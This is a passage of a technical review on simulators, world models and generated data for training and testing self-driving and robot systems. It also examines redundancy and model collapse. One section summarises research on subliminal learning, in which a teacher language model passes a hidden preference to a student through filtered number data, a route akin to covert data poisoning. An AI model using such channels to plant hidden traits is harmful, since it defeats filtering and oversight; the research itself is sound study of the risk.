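Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues' own experiments are more informative. On recordings from nuScenes, a CARLA-trained driver steered correctly through a left turn but barely used the accelerator. The team also ran eight unmodified CARLA drivers in three other simulators. All produced usable commands, but the distances they covered varied widely. SimLingo, for example, drove 130 metres on a route in MetaDrive and 0 metres on a route in AWSIM.

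In AlpaSim, which reconstructs scenes from real recordings, seven of the eight drivers covered between 38 and 42 metres on the harder route. The eighth reached 72 metres, so the route did not end where the others stopped. The seven may have failed at the same place because of something they learned in CARLA, or because of the adapter they shared, which turned their steering into a path for AlpaSim and supplied blank data in place of lidar. Testing a driver that had never trained in CARLA with the same adapter would help separate the two explanations.

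## Generative models and learned simulators as a shared source

If one of CARLA's 37 figures has too-narrow shoulders, an artist can correct its 3D model. A generative model has no such file to edit, because it learned what people look like from recordings and its errors are spread across millions of weights. When a manufacturer trains both of the car's detectors on one generator's output, anything missing from the generator's recordings can be missing from both detectors' training data.

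### From recordings to labelled examples

Let x be a clip of sensor data and c a description of it, such as a caption, a plan of the road with a box for each vehicle, or the car's own steering and braking. Making training data takes four steps:

1. A developer trains the model until its distribution of clips for each description, p(x|c), resembles the recorded clips that fit that description.
2. The developer chooses a description, for example a person lying on a wet road at night.
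3. The model produces a clip. Video models such as the one in NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) start from random noise and remove it step by step, so different noise gives a different clip of the same scene.
4. The boxes in the description become the labels, or another network labels the clip, and a program discards clips that fail its checks.

Recorded driving is a mixture of situations, p(x) = Σ p(c)·p(x|c). When generating data, the developer can change p(c), the frequency of each situation, for example by raising the share of clips that show people lying on the road from one in 100,000 to one in ten. But p(x|c), what such a scene looks like, still comes from what the model learned in training.

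Reconstruction from a recorded drive skips most of this, but reconstructed scenes have flaws away from the recorded route, and Waymo (2026) presents its generative model as a remedy. Learned dynamics models are a third tool, common in robotics. They predict only numbers, not images, such as a robot's joint angles a fiftieth of a second later.

### What Waymo, NVIDIA and Wayve use them for

Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026, mainly as a way to test its driving software and prepare it for rare events, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Engineers can control the simulation by changing the car's actions, the scene layout or a text prompt. They can also replay a real encounter in which the car yielded and check whether it could have safely kept going.

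The model generates camera and lidar data together. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to turn what it had learned from 2D video into point clouds for Waymo's own lidars. The shape of a generated elephant in the point cloud therefore presumably depends on what the model learned from video. If the model gets the legs wrong, they are probably wrong for both sensors, much as they would be with a badly built figure in CARLA.

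NVIDIA's use is closer to mass production of training data. In November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) described Cosmos Data Factory, a set of ready-made workflows that a coding agent can run from two prompts. One workflow generates driving scenarios for training, another changes the weather and lighting in existing videos, and a third makes videos of rare events such as a fall in a warehouse. NVIDIA says Cosmos Data Factory generates driving scenarios 45 times more cheaply than traditional methods.

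Wayve, a British self-driving company, built its GAIA models to cover near-collisions and sudden cut-ins that its recordings lack, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) lists development, training and evaluation as uses for the model. By the start of 2026, Wayve had GAIA-3, which puts more weight on evaluation. Autonomous Vehicle International reported in December 2025 that GAIA-3 generates dangerous variations of a scene and shows how different sensor arrangements would record the same scene.

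World models are popular for testing because, unlike replayed recordings, they can react to the software under test. If new software changes lanes a second earlier than the recorded car did, the other cars in a replay still move as they did in the recording. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) quotes Baidu's Wang Liang, who describes a world model as an examiner. However, a world model is poorly suited to testing systems that were trained on its own output. If it never generates a certain kind of person, that kind is missing from both training and testing, and the tests won't reveal either channel's failure to handle such people. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

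### A robot that had never fallen

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) gives the most thorough public measurement of a missing rare case. It examines the Robotic World Model, a network that predicts the next state of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D from its last 32 states and joint commands. Each state consists of 45 numbers, including joint angles, joint speeds and the speed of the body. Developers train a walking policy by letting it control thousands of simulated copies of the robot inside the network, in runs that roboticists call imagined episodes.

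The model's developers had released 10,000 rows of data, covering 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, during which the robot never fell. Singh rebuilt the simulator, confirmed that its outputs exactly matched those of the released code, and trained new copies on this data. Singh then trained policies in three of the copies and tested the policies in a model of the robot built in MuJoCo, a conventional physics engine.

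In the rebuilt simulators, at most one of 512 imagined episodes (0.2%) ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in MuJoCo. Even when Singh supplied the true states leading up to a fall, the simulators predicted it within 0.2 seconds in only 0 to 12% of cases.

The rewards predicted by the simulators did not reveal the failures. The three failing policies had imagined rewards of 3.79 to 5.13, while a policy trained in the developers' released simulator had an imagined reward of 2.07 and fell in 10% of its MuJoCo episodes. Reinforcement learning maximises predicted reward, so it tends to move the policy towards states where the simulator's errors raise that reward. The failed policies' states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' own policy.

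Training three simulators on the same recordings did not protect against the fault, since the policies from all three failed. This result should worry a manufacturer that plans to train two redundant controllers in two copies of one learned simulator.

The missing falls are probably only part of the explanation. Singh later generated 6 million transitions in MuJoCo, some of them from noisy or random commands, and simulators trained from scratch on that data didn't produce walking policies either. Singh traced part of that failure to two design mistakes, including training for only about a tenth of a pass over the data. The audit also covered only one robot and one gait, and included no hardware.

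Collisions are rare in a vehicle fleet's recordings. If a driving world model learned mostly from near misses, it may simulate late swerves as succeeding more often than they would on the road, and two planners trained in it could both learn to swerve late.

### Motion that could not happen

Singh also measured physically impossible motion. If a joint turns at speed v, its angle should change by about 0.02·v over a step of 0.02 seconds. Singh's kinematic residual is the disagreement between a simulator's predicted joint angles and speeds, divided by the small disagreement in the recordings. The released simulator scored 3.3. Removing the smallest 20% of its weights raised the score to 7.0, and removing half raised it to 363.

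Across 97 simulators, the residual had a rank correlation of 0.95 with prediction error after 100 steps. The correlation fell to 0.83 when a policy chose the commands, which is how developers use such a simulator. A combined score of this kind was also useless for detecting individual bad steps. Predictions can also satisfy the check and still be wrong. When Singh forced the angles to follow the speeds, the error after 368 steps more than doubled.

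Errors also compound because a learned simulator takes its own predictions as input. In simulators trained to predict one step ahead, a small error grew at a rate of 0.61 per second, or about 3.4-fold over two seconds. With training on eight of the simulator's own predicted steps, an error instead shrank to about 42% of its initial size over the same time. The position error of these simulators was still 0.51 metres after two seconds, in which the robot travelled 1.5 metres, compared with 0.45 metres from assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity.

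Waymo reports a related difficulty with generated driving scenes, whose quality is harder to keep stable the longer they run. A developer could apply a version of Singh's check to these scenes. If a pedestrian's lidar points move 1.5 metres between scans a tenth of a second apart, the pedestrian is travelling at 54 km/h and the developer should discard the clip. The check would miss a pedestrian who moves at a normal speed but with a gait no real person has, and both channels could learn that gait.

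### Labels that don't match

The boxes a developer draws on a road plan are correct labels only if the generator follows them. In one version of the *DriveDreamer-RSI* experiment described earlier, about 9% of attempted insertions failed. A more dangerous error occurs when the generator adds a person who has no box in the plan. A model that generates camera and lidar data together may add the person to both, and both detectors then learn to ignore people who are clearly visible.

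A mismatch in time is easier to overlook. Singh found that the robot simulator's released test program supplied each joint command one step (20 milliseconds) late. The delay raised the error of one-step predictions by 55%, but it was not apparent from the code or the overall plots. In generated video at ten frames a second, if the labels lag by one frame, the box around a car crossing at 50 km/h is 1.4 metres behind the car.

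Labelling the finished clip avoids some of these problems, and NVIDIA offers automatic labelling as part of its Data Factory. But the labels then omit whatever the labelling network misses. If it fails to recognise people lying down, for example, it leaves them unlabelled in the training data of every channel that uses its output.

Filters also help. Wayve says that GAIA-3 cut the share of synthetic tests it has to reject to a fifth, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. But a rejection rate leaves out the bad clips that a filter misses, and a detector trains on those.

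### Traces of the generator

A generated clip can have a plausible scene, possible motion and correct labels, and still differ statistically from a real one. One way to measure the difference is to train a classifier to tell generated clips from real ones. Let D be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Given equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier is right with probability

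(1 + D)/2.

A classifier that is right 90% of the time shows that D is at least 0.8. An accuracy of 50% is weaker evidence, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

In the MIT block-pushing experiment, the probes were right every time on the image layer, so D is close to 1 for that hand-built simulator. The same test would take little work on a driving generator. A developer should run it separately on the images and the point clouds, because a trace that appears only in the images can mislead only the camera network.

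A trace left by the generator does the most harm when it correlates with the label, for example if every image of a person lying on the road were generated and most images of empty roads were real. Also generating images of empty roads under the same conditions would remove much of that risk.

### Subliminal learning

Experiments on language models show that a trace unrelated to the task can still affect a network. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A language model, the teacher, is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A program discards every reply that contains anything but numbers, and a fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on the rest. The student sometimes answers "cat" when asked for its favourite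 animal.

The usual explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights, θ₀. The teacher's weights are θ₀ + ε·u, where u is the direction in which learning to love cats moved them and ε is how far. Training on the teacher's numbers changes the student's weights by δ, and the squared distance between student and teacher changes by

|δ|² − 2ε·(δ·u).

If δ points even slightly along u, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher. In a network with the same starting weights, moving along u also increases the preference for cats, whatever the training examples were about.

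Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, found the effect in models that process images. They trained a teacher to prefer pictures of one animal, then had it count coloured shapes and write numbers from a range that depended on the count. They kept only examples with the correct count and format, a filter like those that developers apply to synthetic driving data. Students trained on those examples chose the teacher's animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than students of an unbiased teacher. A preference for a facial feature, such as a beard or glasses, could also pass from teacher to student this way.

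The effect can also reach image generators. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats, then replaced an image generator's text encoder with the student. The generator drew cats more often, but preferences for colours and art styles did not carry over to its images.

Redundancy depends heavily on how much a teacher and student model must have in common for a trait to pass between them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied how much the models shared, using two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo. They counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student.

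| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

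Sharing a base model is therefore unnecessary, but it usually makes the effect much stronger. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because much of the direction that carries a trait is specific to one model. Tang and colleagues found an exception when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word. With this training, the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

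The trace could be as simple as how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, which nobody could spot by inspecting examples one at a time. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at random, matching only those frequencies. These sequences kept 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model's weights and leaves the weights unchanged, and that it vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on whether the test used the same standing instructions as training. One student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with those instructions and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. Tang and colleagues got the effect by training the whole of a much smaller model,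 so LoRA isn't strictly necessary. Some of their strongest results between different models came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

All of these experiments transferred preferences, such as a favourite animal or a type of face, and none tested a fault such as missing a pedestrian. The risk looks small for the car's camera and lidar detectors, because they share no starting weights with each other or with a typical video generator. It looks greater for two planners built on the same vision-language model. NVIDIA designed Cosmos 3 to serve as a vision-language model, a video generator and a robot's policy in a single network. A manufacturer could build both planners from it and train them on clips it generated, which would recreate the conditions under which the effect is strongest.

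### Generators trained on generated data

Generated data can also end up in the next generator's training set. When this happens repeatedly, quality gradually declines, which is called model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real distribution.

Even a perfect generator loses rare cases this way. Suppose a dataset has five clips of an unusual truck, and each generation of the model learns every frequency in its training data exactly. The number of truck clips sampled for the next dataset still varies by chance, and if it reaches zero, no later generation can bring the truck back. If each new dataset replaces the previous one and has the same size, the probability that the truck has disappeared is about 0.7% after one generation, 21% after five and 42% after ten.

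Keeping the old data changes the outcome. Take a model that estimates only one quantity, the average walking speed of pedestrians, from n recordings whose speeds have a known variance σ². The variance of its estimate is σ²/n. If each generation trains only on n samples from the previous model, each adds another σ²/n, and after T generations the variance is T·σ²/n. If generation g instead trains on the real recordings and everything generated since, the newest batch makes up only 1/g of the data and adds σ²/(n·g²). The total is then

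(σ²/n)·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original variance. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this limit.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) likewise concludes that accumulating data avoids collapse rather than merely delaying it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable for a Gaussian distribution when synthetic data replaces all real data, but finds that even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Position* (2025) adds that collapse isn't inevitable even when real data's share of the total shrinks towards zero, as it does when synthetic data accumulates.

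*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict these optimistic results. It proves that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. This paper compares the mixture with the same amount of purely real data, while the optimistic results are about whether errors keep growing. It also allows the synthetic data to be biased. If generated pedestrians walk 0.2 m/s too slowly and make up half the data, the estimated average speed ends up 0.1 m/s too low, however much data there is. Keeping real recordings stops errors from growing without limit, but part of any constant bias remains.

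A car manufacturer has little reason to throw away its recordings, and its fleet keeps adding new ones. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) studies this case and finds that enough newly collected real data prevents collapse. But averages over a whole dataset hide what happens to rare situations. In the tree-hauling-truck study, synthetic clips made up about 1% of the training data but nearly all of the examples of such trucks. Such results apply to a situation only if the dataset keeps some real examples of it.

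Faults can also pass from a simulator to a generator. NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3's generator partly on simulated datasets, including one of driving scenarios. If the people in such a simulator walk stiffly, the generator could learn the stiff walk and reproduce it in people with realistic skin and clothing, which would make the fault harder to notice.

### Can a fleet's recordings fill the fleet's own gaps?

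Generated data may add diversity by recombining what a fleet has recorded. A fleet may have recorded many people lying on grass in parks and many dark, wet roads, but never someone lying on a dark, wet road. A generator can combine the two, and a detector may learn more from the combination than from the separate recordings. A generator can also produce more examples from a few recordings, as Cheng and colleagues' generator did with real clips of tree-hauling trucks. OpenDriveLab, a research group, argues that routine driving data dilutes the dangerous cases, and that developers should reconstruct a failure at an intersection and rerun it ten thousand times with controlled changes.

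The argument that a generator can't add information about the world comes from information theory. A generator trained only on the fleet's recordings computes its output from those recordings and random noise, and the noise contains no information about the world. By the data-processing inequality, the output can't contain more information about real roads than the recordings did. If no recording shows how a leather coat reflects a lidar's beam, the reflection it generates is a guess. Waymo accepts a version of this argument. It says models trained only on a company's own driving data learn from limited experience, which is why it started from Genie 3.

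Each argument holds for a different kind of gap in the recordings. A generator can help with situations that are rare in the recordings, or whose parts the fleet has recorded separately. Information about anything the fleet never recorded in any form has to come from elsewhere, such as public video, a crash report that a developer turns into a layout, or a staged recording. A second generator trained on the same recordings would lack that information too.

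Outside video also helps the camera detector more than the lidar detector, because the internet has plenty of footage of people lying down but little of it comes with lidar data. A model like Waymo's can still generate the point cloud by inferring it from the video and from lidar recordings of other things. The manufacturer of the two-detector car would then have images based on real examples and point clouds inferred from those same images, so an error in the images could reach both detectors. A few lidar recordings of a dummy lying on a test track would probably make the detectors more independent than another thousand generated clips would.

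## Using several simulators or generators

A manufacturer that can't correct one tool's artifacts can add a second tool. If CARLA's pedestrians have shoulders that are too narrow and another simulator's pedestrians don't, training on both should stop a detector from relying on narrow shoulders. This works only if the tools have different faults. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from tests in which researchers ran the same scenarios in two simulators and compared the results.

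### The same test in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, a driver-assistance system that warns of pedestrians ahead. They used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and the scene in both was a straight road with no buildings and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search program looked for dangerous encounters by varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting point. It found 400 in each simulator. PeVi missed the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan encounters and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC ones.

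The researchers then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other. Only 78 of the 229 PreScan failures (34.1%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the 236 Pro-SiVIC failures (89.8%) recurred in PreScan. In 106 of the PreScan failures that did not recur, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, so the simulators differed in how they modelled motion. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian. Only a car speed of at least 72 km/h was reliably associated with failure in both simulators.

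Some of the difference may come from the set-up. The connection between Pro-SiVIC and PeVi lost about a fifth of its messages, although Borg and colleagues repeated each scenario 20 times and used the most common result. The two simulated pedestrians also wore different clothes and ran differently. The researchers ran no road tests, so it is unclear which simulator was closer to reality.

A high overall agreement rate can hide disagreement about failures. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared detailed simulators, such as CARLA, with faster, simpler ones. The two kinds produced the same result on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but nearly all of those scenarios were safe in both. Both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios, less than a tenth of the scenarios in which at least one did.

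### Looking for failures that recur

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) used agreement between simulators to filter test results. Their "digital siblings" are BeamNG, which models vehicles that bend and deform, and Udacity, which models rigid ones. For each type of road, defined by the number and sharpness of its bends, the researchers multiplied a network's failure rates in the two simulators, so the pair predicts a failure only if the network fails in both.

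They compared these predictions with results from Donkey Car, a third simulator that closely models a real toy-sized car. They trained each of three lane-keeping networks once on rendered images and once on images altered to look real, which gave six cases. In four of them, the pair's predictions correlated better with failures in Donkey Car than either simulator's did alone. For one network, DAVE-2, the correlation was 0.71, against 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. In another case, the pair did worse than both (0.45, against 0.47 and 0.52).

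Combining simulators can help when one gives steering errors that are too small and the other gives errors that are too large. With the altered images, DAVE-2 made smaller errors in BeamNG than in Donkey Car and larger ones in Udacity. Pooling the two sets of errors gave a distribution much closer to Donkey Car's, at a distance of 0.010 compared with 0.033 and 0.022 for the simulators separately. With the rendered images, the pooled distance was 0.038, between BeamNG's 0.047 and Udacity's 0.026. Udacity alone matched Donkey Car better in that case, but a developer couldn't have known that without Donkey Car's results.

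Filtering by agreement saves developers from investigating failures that exist only in a simulator. It is risky in safety work, though, because if only the more accurate simulator reproduces a real fault, the product of the two failure rates is zero and the filter removes the fault.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes MultiSim, a program that searches for failures by running every candidate road in two simulators and favouring roads on which the network performs similarly badly in both. On average, 70% of the failures it found also occurred in simulators that the search had not used, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches with one simulator.

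Much of MultiSim's 23-point lead over a single simulator could come from an easier test. With three simulators in total, a failure found with one had to recur in both of the others, while a failure found by MultiSim had to recur in only one. If a failure had a 69% chance of recurring in each of two simulators, independently, it would recur in both about 48% of the time. The real chances are unlikely to be independent, so MultiSim probably has some advantage. Failures found by digital siblings were tested in the same way as MultiSim's, and the result was within five points of MultiSim's.

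The averages also hide large differences between pairs of simulators. When BeamNG and Donkey Car guided the search, 99% of DAVE-2's failures recurred in Udacity, but only about a quarter of those of another driver, TCP, did. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that Udacity's car steered less sharply than the others. If a simulator's car can't take tight bends, almost any failure on a tight bend will recur there, whether or not the network is at fault.

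### Training one controller in three engines

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to training, and proposes randomizing the physics engine as well as settings such as friction and mass. An engine's behaviour also depends on methods built into the software. A contact solver calculates the forces between touching surfaces, an integrator moves everything forward by one time step, and a motor model converts commands into forces. Lei, Zhou and colleagues argue that ordinary domain randomization changes the settings but not these methods, so every randomized version stays close to the original engine.

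In one study, a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, was trained to imitate 14 recorded human movements. Simulated robots practised in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis at the same time, and a single training program learned from all three simulators. A component called the router gave each simulator the same description of the robot and converted units and data formats. Each round of training took 5.0 seconds, only slightly longer than the 4.7 seconds that Genesis, the slowest simulator, took on its own. Training in one simulator after another worked much less well, apparently because the controller forgot what it had learned in the earlier ones.

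The researchers then tested the controllers in MuJoCo, an engine that none of them had been trained in. An attempt counted as a success if the average error in the body's position never exceeded half a metre.

| Trained in | Success in IsaacGym | Success in IsaacSim | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 3.6% |
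| IsaacSim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| All three | 92.9% | 100% | 56.4% |

*PolySim*'s headline result is a 52.8% improvement in MuJoCo over training in IsaacSim alone. The improvement is in percentage points, from 3.6% to 56.4%, and IsaacSim was the weakest of the three single-engine baselines. The gain over IsaacGym alone was 6.4 points. A controller trained in both IsaacSim and Genesis did slightly worse in MuJoCo than one trained in Genesis alone, so adding an engine doesn't always help.

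The benefit is more fairly described as insurance against picking a bad engine. Training in all three engines did slightly better in MuJoCo than training in IsaacGym, the best single engine, and far better than training in a bad one. A developer would not have known before the test that IsaacGym was the best choice, and could expect about 22% success from picking one of the three at random.

The main comparison also left out ordinary domain randomization, the method *PolySim* is meant to improve on. The paper compares the two for only one movement. Controllers trained with randomized settings in IsaacGym or IsaacSim succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo. A controller trained in both engines without randomized settings also succeeded in 10%, and adding Genesis raised that to 100%. Since adding Genesis made the difference, the obvious baseline is a controller trained in Genesis with randomized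 settings, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Finally, Lei and colleagues ran their controllers on a real G1 and report that every deployment succeeded without further training. They give no success rates or errors. They also added ordinary domain randomization for this test and did not try a controller trained in a single engine, so the result shows that the whole method can work on hardware, but not that using several engines was the reason.

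### What the theorem assumes

Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of simulators has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single one. They define a simulator's gap as the largest difference, for any controller under consideration, between the total reward it earns in the simulator and in reality. They then show that

gap ≤ (γ / (1 − γ))·L·Δ.

Δ is the simulator's worst error in predicting the next state, over all states and actions, measured by the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. L limits how quickly a state's value changes as the state changes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. With γ = 0.99 the fraction is 99, which is large because small errors at each step can add up over a long run.

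The mixture in the theorem picks one simulator at random at every step, with fixed probabilities. Let ε be the worst error of the mixture closest to reality. The same formula, with ε in place of Δ, bounds that mixture's gap. *PolySim* assumes that ε is smaller than every single simulator's Δ and concludes that the mixture's gap is no larger than the smallest single-simulator gap.

The assumption fails if all the simulators leave out the same effect. Suppose a car with hot brakes needs 15 metres to stop, and three simulators that ignore brake temperature predict 11, 12 and 13 metres. Any mixture of them predicts between 11 and 13 metres on average, so it is at least 2 metres short. Likewise, if the floor is rigid in all three of *PolySim*'s engines, a controller trained in all three gets no experience of a soft floor.

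A mixture of simulators is no closer to reality than the best of them, even when their errors are in opposite directions. Suppose two simulators predict 13 and 17 metres and the truth is 15. An equal mixture predicts 13 half of the time and 17 the other half, never 15, so it is always 2 metres off, like each simulator alone. Whenever reality has one definite outcome, the mixture's distance from it is the weighted average of the simulators' distances, which can't be smaller than the smallest of them.

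The assumption can still hold because Δ is a worst case over all situations. Suppose one simulator is 4 metres off on snow and exact on gravel, and the reverse is true of another. Each has a worst error of 4 metres, but an equal mixture is off by 2 metres on both surfaces, so its worst error is 2 metres. Under the theorem, it is therefore better to combine simulators that are weak in different situations.

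Even when the assumption holds, the proof is incomplete. It shows that the mixture has a lower upper bound on its gap, which doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. To conclude that the gap is smaller, the paper asserts that some controller always reaches a single simulator's bound. That isn't true in general, since a simulator can be badly wrong about something that doesn't affect the reward. The theorem also assumes that someone who knows the real world chooses the best mixture, and that the simulator can change at every step, whereas in *PolySim*'s training each simulated robot stays in its own engine.

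Training in several engines should also help for a simpler reason. If a car needs 13 metres to stop in one simulator and 17 in another, a car trained to stop safely in both learns to leave 17 metres, which is also enough in reality. The reasoning is the same as for domain randomization, but the engines vary as well as the settings.

### Pooled or separate simulators

Suppose the manufacturer of the two-detector car buys a second simulator. The manufacturer can train both detectors on scenes from both simulators, or train the camera network on scenes from one and the lidar network on scenes from the other.

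Pooling usually improves each network on its own. In the MultiSim experiments, the TCP driver, which came with an image-processing part trained in CARLA, failed consistently in the three other simulators. After Sorokin and colleagues retrained it on pooled data from those three, it completed every preliminary test road in each of them. *PolySim* also reports a benefit from pooling, but with a small loss in IsaacGym, where the controller trained in all three engines succeeded in 92.9% of attempts, compared with 100% for the IsaacGym specialist.

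For a car with two redundant detectors, the number of people both miss matters more. The table shows which detectors have each kind of fault.

| Fault | Pooled simulators | Separate simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Situation missing from one simulator | Neither detector | One detector |
| Artifact of one simulator that pooled training removes | Neither detector | One detector |
| Artifact of one simulator that pooled training doesn't remove | Both detectors | One detector |
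| Fault in both simulators | Both detectors | Both detectors |

Separation has an advantage only in the third row, so the choice depends heavily on how well pooled training removes artifacts. Ideally, the network learns to ignore a cue that works in one simulator and fails in the other, because that cue is unreliable. But a network that can distinguish the two simulators can keep a separate set of cues for each. This is a realistic concern, because the probes in the MIT block-pushing experiment identified simulated images perfectly. Pooling would then give both detectors the artifacts of both simulators, which is worse than using one simulator for everything.

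In MultiSim's experiments, DAVE-2 had trained on data from all three simulators. It still sometimes drifted into the left lane in BeamNG, on a short stretch of road before a left turn, but it kept to its lane in Donkey Car. The difference could come from the physics, the rendering or what the network had learned about each simulator, and nobody has separated these possible causes.

Pooling the simulators' data handles coverage gaps better than training each detector on a separate simulator, because a detector trained on a rare situation usually still misses some cases. Suppose only one simulator includes people in wheelchairs, and a detector trained on them misses 20% of them, while a detector that has never trained on them misses them all. With separate simulators, the car fails to brake for 20% of wheelchair users, since only one detector can recognise them. With pooled data, both detectors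 can, and the car fails to brake for between 4% (if their misses are independent) and 20% (if they miss the same people).

The manufacturer can get most of both benefits by writing down each rare situation once, building it in both simulators, and training each detector on its own simulator's version. Both detectors would then learn about wheelchair users, but from different 3D models, physics and labels. This takes work. Borg and colleagues needed considerable engineering effort to move PeVi and one nearly empty street to a second simulator, which they did during a two-month research visit.

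Training each detector on a different simulator need not make it much weaker if the manufacturer matches the simulators to the sensors. Borg and colleagues describe PreScan as focused on physics and Pro-SiVIC as specialised in accurate sensor models. A lidar network would probably learn more from a simulator that models how materials reflect infrared light than from CARLA, whose lidar ignores materials. The camera network could be trained on whichever simulator renders people best.

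This argument is still untested, because none of these experiments trained two redundant detectors both ways and counted the people whom both missed. Such an experiment would be cheap and very useful, since a manufacturer would need that count before working out the benefit to the whole car.

### What different tools have in common

Two simulators with different names may share many parts. CARLA and AirSim, a simulator best known for drones, both use versions of the Unreal game engine, according to *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021). *CARLA-Air* (2026) lists the driving simulator LGSVL and the drone simulator Flightmare as using a different engine, Unity. A dataset's name may not show which simulator produced it. SHIFT was generated with CARLA, so a manufacturer that trained one detector on SHIFT and the other on its own CARLA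 scenes would have used the same simulator for both.

Published descriptions aren't always reliable about what software a simulator is built on. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco describe BeamNG as based on Unreal, while the 2021 survey lists it among the simulators with their own physics engines. A manufacturer should check the software itself or ask the vendor.

The choice of tools is also fairly small. In *Choose Your Simulator Wisely*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found only two actively maintained open-source simulators that they classed as comprehensive, CARLA and VISTA. The maintainers of AirSim and LGSVL had stopped supporting them. VISTA would complement CARLA well in one respect, because it creates new sensor views from real recordings and so doesn't depend on a stock of figures made by artists.

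| Shared part | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Game engine | Unreal in CARLA and AirSim | Render the same object under the same light in both tools, and compare the edges and shadows with a photograph |
| Physics library | NVIDIA's PhysX in IsaacGym and IsaacSim | Repeat a measured manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop, in both |
| 3D models | Pedestrians from the same stock library | Compare body proportions and walking movements, since file names can change |
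| Maps | Road layouts imported from OpenStreetMap | Lay one road network over the other, and test on roads that are in neither |
| Scenario list | One road generator for BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey Car | Search crash reports for situations that are missing from both tools |
| Labels or expert driver | One autopilot formula in all three of those simulators | Compare a sample with labels or driving from people |
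| Base generative model | Cosmos Transfer and Cosmos-Drive | Train a classifier to tell one generator's clips from real ones, then try it on the other's |

The classifier test for generators works because the classifier learns only the first generator's traces. If it also recognises most of the second generator's clips as artificial, the generators leave similar traces, and two detectors trained on their clips could rely on the same traces. Even if it doesn't, the generators may share faults that the classifier did not rely on, such as a stiff walk.

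Researchers often give simulators shared parts to make a comparison fair. Biagiola and colleagues gave every simulator the same kind of two-lane road, with white edges and a yellow centre line, on a flat green field. *PolySim*'s router gives all its engines one description of the robot's joints, motors and friction. If that description overstates a motor's strength, IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis all share the error, and training in all three can't correct it. A manufacturer that wants independent detectors should let such values differ between its simulators, within the range it has measured.

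A common engine or developer is a reason to check two simulators for shared faults, but it doesn't prove that they behave alike. Udacity and Donkey Car both use Unity, yet BeamNG's failures correlated better with Donkey Car's than Udacity's did in five of Biagiola and colleagues' six cases. IsaacGym and IsaacSim both come from NVIDIA, but controllers trained in IsaacGym succeeded in 32.1% of attempts in IsaacSim, while those trained in Genesis succeeded in 72.1%. Unrelated tools can also contain the same simplification. The kinematic bicycle model, in which tyres never slip, is used both in CARLA's scripted experts and in the simple simulator that *SimFusion* compared with CARLA.

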